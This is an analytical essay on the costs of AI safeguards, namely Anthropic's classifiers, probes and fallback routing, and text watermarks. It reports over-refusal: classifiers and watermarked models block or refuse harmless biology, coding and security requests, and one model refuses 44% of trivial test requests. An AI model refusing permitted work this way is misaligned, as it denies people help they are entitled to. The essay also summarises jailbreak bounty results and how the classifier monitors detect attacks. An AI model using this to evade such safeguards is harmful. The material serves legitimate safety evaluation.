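The classifiers may still have blocked some conversations. An increase of 0.38 percentage points is 19 conversations out of 5,000, and Anthropic calculated a margin of error for each refusal rate separately, which makes small differences hard to detect. Classifiers can only add refusals, so if Claude's own answers were the same in both conditions, the classifiers caused all 19 extra refusals.

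The 4.4% figure is also weak evidence of how the classifiers fare against skilled attackers. In February 2025 Anthropic put a classifier-protected Claude online for a week with eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people got it to answer at least one. Four people got answers to all eight, but only in the last two days, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. The conditions favoured the attackers, since an automatic grader told them at once how well they had done and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

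### Judging the answer together with the question

The 2025 system had one classifier for requests and another for answers, and the answer classifier did not receive the request. "Use twice as much and keep it cold" might be advice about bread dough or about a nerve agent. A classifier given only the answer cannot distinguish the two, so it will sometimes block harmless answers and sometimes allow harmful ones.

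Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It reads the question, then checks the answer in small batches as the model writes it, using the question as context. They set both designs to refuse the same share of ordinary conversations and paid people to try to make the protected models answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Attackers found 13 of these vulnerabilities in about 695,000 attempts against the older design and 2 in about 226,000 against the exchange classifier.

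The new design needed 50% more computation because a larger model now had to read the answers as well as the questions. It made attacks harder, and attackers were already losing some of the model's capability. Two attacks of the kind that could get past the older design lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The gap between the two results suggests that other attacks could weaken the model less.

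### A cheap check on everything, an expensive one on a few

To reduce the cost, the team put a small classifier in front of the large one, an arrangement called a cascade. The small classifier reads everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. If it costs *c*<sub>1</sub> per exchange, the large one costs *c*<sub>2</sub>, and a share *e* of exchanges goes on to the large one, the average cost is

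$$C=c_1+e\,c_2$$

The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic, for an average of 0.43*c*<sub>2</sub>. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the first exchange classifier. More than half of that improvement came from a newer large classifier and more efficient software, which cut compute by a factor of three without the cascade.

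A cascade can also reduce wrong refusals. If a harmless question about toxins triggers the small classifier, the user still gets an answer as long as the large one lets the question through. The small classifier's false alarms use extra computation but don't block answers on their own, so the developer can set it to catch almost every attack.

By the formula, the small classifier still accounted for 77% of the cascade's cost, and the team's next step was to replace it with something almost free. A model already computes activations for every token it reads or writes. A linear probe turns them into a score with a single weighted sum:

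$$z_t=v\cdot a_t+b$$

Here *a<sub>t</sub>* is the list of activations at token *t*, and the probe learns the weights *v* and the constant *b* from labelled examples. A higher score means harm is more likely. For a model like Google's Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The classifier therefore needs about 20,000 times as many operations as the probe.

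A single flag stops the answer, so a probe that reacted to every alarming word would ruin many harmless conversations. During training, the team averaged the scores over 16 tokens in a row, so that one odd word counted for little. They also weighted the training loss towards the points where the probe was most confident of harm:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t w_t\,\ell_t\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

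where *ℓ<sub>t</sub>* is the prediction error at token *t* and *z̄<sub>t</sub>* is the averaged score. A confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation gets a heavy penalty. The innocent opening of a conversation that later turns harmful gets almost none, so the probe doesn't learn to treat ordinary introductions as suspicious.

On about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, the probe did almost as well as the large classifier. It flagged harmless scientific requests more often, however, even though the team had set both to refuse the same 0.1% of general chat. A scientist would have been worse off with the probe alone. In the finished system, the probe only decides which exchanges go on to the large classifier, and blocking depends on a combined score:

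$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The combination beat either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. But the probe has slightly more than half the weight, so the combination may keep some of the probe's tendency to flag science.

The finished system passed 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier. With *c*<sub>1</sub> close to zero, the average computation is about 0.055*c*<sub>2</sub>, an eighth of the earlier cascade's. The table shows the paper's comparison of the four designs, with the older design's extra computation set to 100.

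| Design | Extra computation | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined score | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

Protection improved while computing costs fell because the team stopped using most of the computation on ordinary conversations. Reading the activations takes almost no computation, and they contain information that an outside classifier can't get from the text. A strong classifier is practical to run when it reads only one exchange in eighteen.

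Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers add roughly 1% to the model's own computation, down from 23.7%. This fits the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%.

Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's summary suggests. Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38 points in the 2025 study, but that earlier figure is based on 19 conversations and was not significantly different from zero. Compared with the older design in the table, the drop is about a third. The two intermediate designs refused less real traffic than the final one. The final system blocks about 140 more queries per million than the cascade of two classifiers, but uses an eighth of the computation. Some of the extra refusals may come from differences in traffic, because the designs protected different models.

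The evidence on protection is weaker than the rates make it look. The final system's rate rests on one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. If that system were as easy to break as the 2025 design, there would still be about a 15% chance of it having at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two systems. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the 2025 design. A difference at least that large in favour of the newer designs would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time. Both calculations treat attempts as independent, which is a generous assumption because one person may make thousands. No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Experts outside the programme had found some for the cascade of two classifiers, but they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

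OpenAI also uses two stages, as Cunningham and colleagues describe. A fast classifier checks whether the content is related to biology, and if it is, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it. Anthropic's probe checks for signs of an attack instead of a topic. Filtering by topic sends every biologist's question to the second classifier, which does no harm if that classifier is accurate but makes biologists more dependent on it than other users are.

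### Claude Fable 5's broad launch

The classifiers in the two studies covered a narrow subject, and Anthropic's older biology classifiers likewise blocked only a small selection of weapons-related questions. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it was no longer certain that this was enough, because its models had become better at real scientific tasks and it feared that well-resourced groups would seek help with very risky biological research. Fable 5 therefore sent almost all biology and most chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. It also rerouted cybersecurity requests and suspected distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a competing model.

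Fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes justified and mistaken fallbacks on every subject, so it isn't a false positive rate.

Anthropic said that in the other 95% of sessions, Fable 5 performed virtually as well as Mythos 5. In the remaining sessions, a fallback may affect more than one answer. Anthropic's help page says that after a fallback in one of its apps, the conversation stays with the Opus model until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the classifier again, because the original request is still part of the conversation. If a scientist's third question out of twenty causes a fallback, eighteen answers could come from the weaker model, even if only one question looked risky.

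For cybersecurity, Anthropic later published the rules that its classifiers were meant to follow. They sort requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual-use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known defenders |
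| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, reading logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, although the safety margin catches some |

Most of the safety margin lies in the low-risk category. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and expected this to frustrate users. A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier's boundary reaches only requests that were probably harmless, and has to get much further to reach anything dangerous.

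### The July return

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred access by foreign nationals. The company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 stayed unavailable to the public until July 1, a loss that test scores don't measure.

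The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested weaker models on the same material. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and all eight models it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

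Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and its own list of benign uses includes debugging. Mercor measured a ten-point drop in software engineering after the return, nearly all of it in diagnosing faults, which is consistent with what Anthropic described.

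This classifier is the hardest of Fable 5's safeguards to justify by the misuse it prevented. According to Anthropic, the behaviour the classifier blocked gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from a cheaper model. Its main benefit may have been helping to get the export controls lifted. For a programmer, an impaired Fable 5 was still better than none, but that comparison depends on the government's decision and is little evidence of whether the classifier made anyone safer.

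### Narrower rules in August and September

In August, Anthropic updated its biology classifier. Over several weeks, it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic reports that this reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. The update reached its own apps and developer platform on August 6, but customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer.

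A better list and new examples produced a reduction of that size, which suggests that much of the original loss came from a crude classifier. Patients, students and doctors gained the most. Researchers gained much less, because Fable 5.1 kept the same biology safeguards and their dual-use requests still fell back to another model, now the newer Opus 5.

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1 with changes to the cybersecurity safeguards. News reports describe the main figure differently. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports a 60% reduction in false positives, while Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Only the reduction in false positives would show that the classifier had become more accurate, because an intervention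 may be correct.

The term "false positive" is ambiguous. The Anthropic system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. But the safety margin consists of harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. A user would call such a block a mistake, but a count that follows this definition could leave it out.

Part of the reduction came from a rule change that lets everyone use Fable 5.1 to search source code for flaws. Its classifiers still block the same search in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need because they often lack the source. Anthropic's test results suggest this was a good place to loosen the rules, because blocking source-code searches would have hindered defenders while withholding almost nothing that Opus 5 couldn't do. In a test on open-source software, Mythos 5.1, the stronger model, found a flaw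 in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%. Mythos 5.1 was much better at exploiting flaws, with full marks on 17 targets against 4 for Opus 5.

Anthropic also collected cybersecurity requests to earlier models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 did. Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than Opus 5, so Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for it.

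The safeguards still lowered performance on ordinary programming too. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points to a 5.1-point gap between Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which Anthropic attributed to the cybersecurity safeguards, and describes the affected tasks as involving no cybersecurity. The corresponding gap for the June models was 3.7 points, but the system card for the September models lists a newer version of the test, so the increase doesn't show that the safeguards got worse. The gap does show that safeguards can still cause a noticeable loss on long technical tasks after a large drop in false alarms.

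Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, also has what Anthropic calls strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. On the help page, which covers all three Fable models, Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity, even though the models can help with routine tasks. It still advises against using them for professional biology research or drug development. Biology requests and a narrow set of requests about building AI models fall back to Opus 5, while offensive security requests fall back to the older Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract a model's private reasoning do not fall back to another model.

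Anthropic charges for requests blocked before any output in biology, distillation and AI development because, it says, its false positive rates were lowest in these categories as of September 2026. It doesn't charge for such blocks in other categories, including cybersecurity, which implies that the cybersecurity classifier still had a higher false positive rate than the biology one.

### Was it right to launch broadly and refine later?

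Anthropic argued for starting with a broad filter because it could correct a wrongly blocked health question within weeks, but no later update could undo help already given to someone making a weapon. Starting this way also let people who never asked about biology use Fable 5 sooner.

The system card gives some support for making classifiers strict rather than the model. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without its classifiers on sensitive but acceptable requests in seven languages. The model refused none of them through the developer interface and 0.34% in the chat app, where extra instructions apply. On harmful requests through the developer interface, 94.67% of its responses were harmless, and the rest gave some help by a deliberately strict grading standard. That is probably too much help for the most dangerous subjects, where a classifier can block such requests without making the model refuse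 more requests on other subjects.

Fallback also looks better when the alternative is having only an older model. On Agents' Last Exam, the benchmark of long tasks, Fable 5's overall pass rate was 22.0%, including diverted tasks, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Opus 4.8 alone passed 15.8%. If Anthropic would otherwise have withheld Fable 5, its users were better off on average even with the interruptions. A professional biologist, whose requests nearly all went to Opus 4.8, was about as well off after the release as in the month before.

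Critics still had reasons to complain. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* (2026) reports that the blocking became a running joke and that some sessions stopped mid-task. Joseph Perla, who runs a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

Some security experts warned instead that the safeguards might be too weak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces*. Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test before the launch, although more than 1,000 hours of testing in an outside bug bounty had produced none.

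For biology, Anthropic's approach was defensible because the possible harm was extreme and the correction came within two months. That doesn't justify every wide margin, because the case for blocking a virology protocol is much stronger than the case for blocking a question about symptoms. The August rewrite was also so quick that Anthropic might have been able to write the exceptions for everyday health questions before June. It had decided that a delay of weeks or months was worse, and the users who wanted Fable 5 for programming probably agreed.

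### What a drop in fallbacks can hide

The reductions of 85% and 60% describe how often the safeguards act. They don't reveal how many harmful requests now get through. A blocked request may be harmful or harmless, so the total number of fallbacks is

$$F=\text{harmful requests blocked}+\text{harmless requests blocked}$$

Suppose the June classifier blocked 1,000 biology requests, 2 of them harmful, and the August classifier blocked 150 of the same requests. The number of blocked requests would fall by 85% whether the August classifier caught both harmful requests and removed 850 false alarms, or missed one and removed 849. When harmful requests are this rare, the fallback rate hardly changes even if the classifier starts to miss half of them.

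Developers also need to report recall, the share of harmful requests a classifier catches. They can't calculate it from ordinary traffic, because a harmful request that gets through looks like any other answered question. They have to run the old and new classifiers on the same set of known harmful requests. Anthropic says it verified that the August classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no rate in its announcement. It may not have intended the new classifier to catch everything the old one did, since it deliberately reclassified some requests as allowed.

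The evidence for cybersecurity is better. In the system card, Fable 5.1's classifiers get the maximum score on Anthropic's test of harmful requests, so the drop in false alarms did not come with more misses on that test. A maximum score can hide small differences, and real attackers will try things the test doesn't contain, so Anthropic also ran an automated attacker. Fable 5.1 was about as hard for it to break as Fable 5. Two outside companies sent more than 13,000 requests between them and got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. A third, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information on two, both dual-use.

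## Watermarks in generated text

A watermark changes how the software picks each word, so that the choices form a pattern that someone with a secret key can later detect. This affects nearly every answer, whereas a classifier blocks a few and leaves the rest alone. A watermark doesn't stop anyone from generating harmful text, but it can help expose fake news, impersonation or cheating afterwards. Because it blocks nothing, any loss of capability shows up mainly as worse answers.

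### How a green-list watermark works

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score *l*, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_i e^{l_i}}$$

The software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. If "grey" has a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4, it picks "grey" six times in ten. Some applications use greedy decoding instead, which always takes the most likely token.

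Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a way to bias this choice. Before each token, the software combines the previous token with a secret key to seed a random number generator. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest. The software then adds a bonus δ to the logit of every green token, so a green token *k* gets the probability

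$$\hat p_k=\frac{e^{l_k+\delta}}{\sum_{i\in R}e^{l_i}+\sum_{i\in G}e^{l_i+\delta}}$$

where *G* and *R* are the green and red lists. For a red token, the top of the fraction is just *e* to the power of its logit.

Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists without running the model. The detector counts the green tokens, |*s*|<sub>G</sub>, in a text of *T* tokens and calculates how far the count is above what chance would produce:

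$$z=\frac{|s|_G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

In one example from the paper, a quarter of the vocabulary was green, so a person writing 36 tokens would use about 9 green ones. The watermarked text had 28, which would happen by chance about 6 times in 100 trillion. If the detector flags only texts with *z* above 4, it wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 human texts.

A bonus of 2 multiplies a green token's weight by *e*², or about 7.4. Suppose a weather report could continue with "grey", which is green, or "overcast", which is red, and each has a probability of 0.5. The bonus raises "grey" to

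$$\frac{7.4\times0.5}{7.4\times0.5+0.5}\approx0.88$$

This may do no harm, since either word would suit the reader. Now suppose that the correct next token in a computer program is red and has a probability of 0.99, while a wrong token is green and has 0.01. The wrong token rises to

$$\frac{7.4\times0.01}{7.4\times0.01+0.99}\approx0.07$$

and in a program, one wrong token can be enough to break everything.

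### Why exact answers are at risk

Code, mathematics and short factual answers have low entropy, which means one token is usually much more likely than the rest. *WaterMod* (2025) found lower entropy in mathematics and code than in ordinary prose. In an example from Kirchenbauer's team, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack". A stricter watermark that banned red tokens would sometimes make it impossible to write the name. Giving the other tokens a bonus makes a correct red word only slightly less likely, but an exact answer may contain many such words.

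Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the colours at each step are independent. If the correct token has a probability of 0.99 and a single wrong one has 0.01, a bonus of 2 for green tokens raises the average chance of a mistake from 1% to about 2.3%, because the bonus adds more risk when only the wrong token is green than it removes when only the correct one is. A program with 20 such tokens would be free of these mistakes 82% of the time without the watermark and 63% of the time with it.

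Greedy decoding would avoid these errors, since 0.93 is still more than 0.07. But with two candidates and a bonus of 2, it would pick a wrong green token over a correct red one whenever the red token's original probability was below about 0.88.

Low entropy also makes the watermark harder to detect, because the bonus rarely changes which token the model generates. To mark a short piece of code reliably, a developer would need a larger bonus, which would cause more errors.

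In *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks*, Ajith, Singh and Pruthi (2023) made an early attempt to measure how much watermarks reduce model performance. They tested the green-list watermark and two variants, EWD and SIR, on versions of LLaMA, Mistral and OPT with about 7 billion parameters. They made each watermark strong enough for the detector to catch 75% of marked 50-token passages while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones. For each task, they calculated a normalised score, the share of the model's advantage over guessing that remained with the watermark. The table summarises the losses they reported, as a share of that advantage.

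| Task | Tests | Typical loss |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, such as yes-or-no questions | BoolQ, SST-2, CB | 10–20% |
| Multiple choice | HellaSwag, PIQA | About 7% |
| Short answers about a passage | SQuAD, DROP | 10–15% |
| Translation from English | French, German | 5–15% |

SIR often did worse, and LLaMA lost 49% of its advantage on SST-2, a test of whether a review is positive or negative.

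Performance fell most on classification because the whole answer is one token. Every prompt also ended with the same word, such as "Answer:", so the green-list method used the same lists for every question. If the key made "yes" green and "no" red, the watermark pushed the model towards "yes" throughout the test. A random key had a 19% chance of reducing OPT to guessing on BoolQ. The multiple-choice options averaged 17 to 34 words, so each contained a similar share of green tokens and their ranking changed little.

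These figures are mainly of historical interest. The models are old and small, they answered classification questions without writing out their reasoning, and Ajith and colleagues did not test the distortion-free watermarks that companies now use. They had only weak evidence for their suggestion that stronger models might lose less performance. With the green-list watermark, LLaMA's average normalised score rose from 0.92 at 7 billion parameters to 0.94 at 13 billion, but its score on DROP fell from 0.86 to 0.81.

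Newer tests still find losses on tasks that need exact answers. *RMCW* (2026) tested several watermarks with Llama-3.1-8B on 974 beginner-level Python problems. Its own method and two older ones scored about the same, all below the unwatermarked model. With another scheme, PRC, only 13.3% of the programs passed their tests. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) covers models that can fill in text out of order. It reports small average losses, with the largest on a programming test, a mathematics test and MMLU.

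For reasoning models, a developer can avoid much of the damage by watermarking only the final answer. Marking the reasoning has little purpose if users never see it. Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, tested watermarks on medical questions. Marking the reasoning made outputs up to 69% longer and the reasoning worse, whereas marking only the final answer preserved output length and reasoning quality. *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (2026) takes the same approach, and accuracy on AIME mathematics problems was 71.34% with its watermark, compared with 71.52% without one.

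### How SynthID-Text avoids a bias on average

A distortion-free watermark leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average over all possible keys. If *P*(*y* | *x*) is the model's probability of answer *y* to prompt *x*, the requirement is

$$E_{\text{key}}\big[P(y\mid x,\text{key})\big]=P(y\mid x)$$

Sampling needs random numbers anyway, so such a watermark replaces ordinary ones with numbers calculated from the key and the preceding words. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024 as *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, does this with a knockout tournament for each token:

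1. The software combines the key with the last few tokens. The result gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament.
2. It draws candidates from the model's own probabilities. A tournament of three rounds has eight candidates, and the same token can appear more than once.
3. It pairs the candidates. The one with the higher score for that round wins, and a random choice settles ties.
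4. The winners go on to the next round, which uses new scores, until one token is left. The model outputs that token.

The detector recalculates the scores and checks whether the text's tokens have more 1s than chance would produce. After one round, the probability of token *x* is

$$p'(x)=p(x)\,\big[1+g(x)-G\big]$$

where *g*(*x*) is the token's score and *G* is the total probability of all tokens that score 1. Over all keys, *g*(*x*) and *G* both average one half, so they cancel and leave *p*(*x*).

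The table uses the earlier example, in which a wrong token has a 1% chance of being chosen. It shows that chance under a green list that contains half the tokens and gives them a bonus of 2, and after one tournament round.

| Which token the key favours | Green list | One tournament round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong token | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Neither | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Correct token | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Average over keys | 2.3% | 1.0% |

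More rounds strengthen the signal and leave the average chance of a wrong token at 1%. With a fixed key, however, each round makes the choice less random, and after 30 rounds the key and the preceding words almost determine the token. The software would nearly always pick the correct token in about 99 of 100 such contexts and nearly always pick the wrong one in the other.

Someone who asks the same question again may therefore get a more similar answer than without the watermark. According to the *Nature* paper, SynthID-Text does reduce variety between answers, but by less than Gumbel sampling, an older distortion-free method, at the same level of detectability. This is a loss for someone who wants ten ideas for a product name or several independent attempts at a proof, even if each answer is as good as before.

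SynthID-Text uses repeated-context masking to limit the problem within a single answer. When the same few tokens occur a second time, the software samples the next token without the watermark. Otherwise a recurring phrase might always lead to the same next word.

The other sacrifice is detectability. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025) presents distortion-free watermarks designed for low-entropy text and proves a limit for detectors that give each token a score of 0 or 1. If the most likely token has probability λ, the worst-case signal is proportional to 1 − λ, so it is fifty times weaker at λ = 0.99 than at λ = 0.5. A developer who wants more signal can use a version of SynthID-Text that distorts the probabilities, but then the bias no longer averages out.

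The watermark barely slows generation. On Gemma 7B, a small Google model, the 30-round tournament increased the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57%. Large services often use a small model to draft several tokens for the large one to check. The paper describes one way to combine this with the watermark that keeps the speed but may weaken detection, and another that keeps the detection but may be slower.

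### Changes in refusals and truthfulness

Watermarking can also affect which requests a model refuses. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) compared the green-list watermark with Gumbel sampling on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Both methods lowered truthfulness scores for all four models, and the green list lowered them more. Phi-3-Mini refused more harmless requests, up 14.2% under the green list and 43.5% under Gumbel sampling. Qwen2-7B refused fewer, down 7.0% and 9.1% respectively, but gave more unsafe answers. The rates for the other two models barely changed.

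The Gumbel result is surprising because the method should change nothing on average. Verma and colleagues attribute it to the reduced randomness of each answer. The fixed key may matter too, much as it did in the yes-or-no tests. In a chat, every answer starts after the same formatting marker. If the watermark's random numbers depend only on the last few tokens, the same numbers help choose the first word of every answer, and a key that favours "Sorry" over "Sure" could raise the refusal rate across a whole test. A different key might lower the rate, but users get whichever key the company picked.

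To remedy this, they generated two to four watermarked answers and kept the one that a separate reward model rated highest. This largely restored truthfulness, safety and helpfulness without harming detection, but it multiplies the computation needed for generation. It also needs different answers to choose from, and ordinary Gumbel sampling produces the same answer every time under a fixed key. They therefore had to add some randomness, so the method was no longer strictly distortion-free.

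These tests sampled directly from the models' probabilities, a setting called temperature 1. Many products use a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and the researchers saw appreciable harm only at temperatures above 0.6. A typical chatbot may therefore be affected less.

### The test on 20 million Gemini answers

The *Nature* paper has the largest test of a watermark on real users. Google randomly sent some Gemini chatbot requests to a model with the distortion-free version of SynthID-Text, and an equal number to the same model without it. Across about 20 million answers, the thumbs-up share of all ratings was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down share was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

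In a smaller experiment, people compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers from Gemma 7B to 3,000 questions and showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Automated benchmarks showed no significant difference either. These results are good evidence that the watermark doesn't noticeably worsen ordinary conversation, where most users would encounter it.

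Thumbs ratings are weak evidence about specialist work. Few people rate answers, so there are far fewer than 20 million ratings. If 1% of answers got a rating and 30% of the ratings were negative, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.4 percentage points. If specialist questions made up 1% of the ratings, their thumbs-down rate could rise by 40 percentage points before the overall result moved outside that margin.

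Users also have to notice a mistake before they can give the response a low rating. A patient might give a thumbs-up to a clear explanation that names the wrong drug, and a programmer might rate some code before running it.

In their medical study, Rieff and colleagues looked for mistakes of this kind. They tested five watermarks, including SynthID, and 18 models on 2,000 questions from US medical licensing exams and another 2,000 with medical images. They set each watermark to the lowest strength at which the detector caught at least 99% of marked answers. They then used a judge model, which they checked against two physicians, to examine both the reasoning and the chosen option.

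With watermarking, accuracy mostly stayed within the margin of error, but the reasoning often got worse. On Phi-4-14B with a distorting version of SynthID, accuracy fell by 3.2 points, while the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning rose from 11.4% to 26.3%. Watermarked answers included "Pentaprazole" instead of the stomach drug pantoprazole, and "plutonium channels" instead of potassium channels. The medical model Lingshu-7B produced 39.2 more invented terms per 100 questions with SynthID than without it.

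These are among the worst cases, and meeting the 99% detection requirement often took a strong watermark. DipMark, a distortion-free method, did the least damage but still significantly increased flawed reasoning on Phi-4-14B. The models had at most 70 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may be less affected. Still, a thumbs rating or an exam score would not reveal most of these errors, which could mislead a doctor reading the explanation.

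### The European duty to mark text

Watermarks are becoming hard to avoid because Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), this duty has applied since August 2, 2026, to systems placed on the market from that date, while older systems had until December 2 to comply.

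The Act requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but these requirements do not include preserving the quality of the output. However, providers must consider the limits of different kinds of content, the cost and the state of the art, which arguably allows them to mark code or short facts more lightly.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives companies a way to show that they comply. Signatories commit to adding an imperceptible watermark, except in very short text. Free-form text longer than 200 tokens needs one even if detection is less reliable than for long documents. A watermark that readers don't notice could still make the text less accurate, because readers may also miss an error such as a wrong drug name.

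Anthropic signed the code in July. Its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says the company uses a version of SynthID-Text that has no practical effect on quality, and that internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability. It also says the watermark isn't applied where an answer must be exact, such as after "2 + 2 =", meaning that when one token is nearly certain, there is almost no choice for the watermark to influence. Computer code therefore carries less of the watermark than most text, though comments in the code allow more choice.

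The announcement drew strong objections. Gruber (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* that a writing tool should not give up any clarity or quality to record where a text came from. This objection is strongest against green lists, which deliberately favour some words over others. A distortion-free watermark doesn't make any one answer worse on average, so an objection to it has to be based on a loss of variety or on the effects of a fixed key.

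Outsiders can't easily check which of these descriptions fits Claude. Desyatirikov (2026) points out in *Watermark Claims Under Test* that Anthropic hasn't disclosed the watermark's settings, and that an outside auditor has no copy of the same model without it. When he tried to detect the watermark without the key, a published test found nothing in ten attempts on Fable 5.1, and his redesigned test found a pattern he couldn't firmly attribute to a watermark. The model refused 44% of the requests in the redesigned test, which only asked it to copy a long number and choose one of four fruits.

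Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to Europe. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models with text watermarks, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2, so users outside Europe can't avoid the watermark by choosing an older model from those listed. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the sampling settings, but those settings also affect quality, so changing them would not isolate the watermark's effect. Answers saved from an older model before Anthropic added the watermark might serve as a baseline, as long as nothing else has changed. Anthropic could run a cleaner test by having specialists compare answers from the same model with and without the watermark.

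## Who bears the cost, and who should

A watermark affects nearly every answer, so everyone who uses the model shares any loss it causes. With most other safeguards, the loss falls mainly on certain users. Some of it depends on a person's field of work. For example, models refused student defenders' security requests nearly three times as often when the requests contained attack-related words. The loss also depends in part on factors unrelated to risk, such as the language a person writes in.

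### Users who write in other languages

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tested whether refusal training costs speakers of some languages more than others. They took four open-weight models and made an unprotected version of each by editing the weights to suppress a single direction in the activations that is associated with refusing. Both versions then answered 300 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, in English and in translations into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini compared each pair of answers and picked the more useful one, with instructions not to reward refusals. The cost in language *L* is

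$$\text{Cost}_L=P(\text{unprotected answer preferred}\mid L)$$

so 50% means that the two versions were equally useful. The table gives these percentages and the gap between the other languages and English. The last column repeats the comparison using only pairs of answers of similar length, because a judge may simply prefer longer answers.

| Model | English | Average of the other five | Gap | Gap at similar length |
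|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5 | 36.8 | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4 | 39.4 | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1 | 50.7 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4 | 47.1 | −10.3 | −5.9 |

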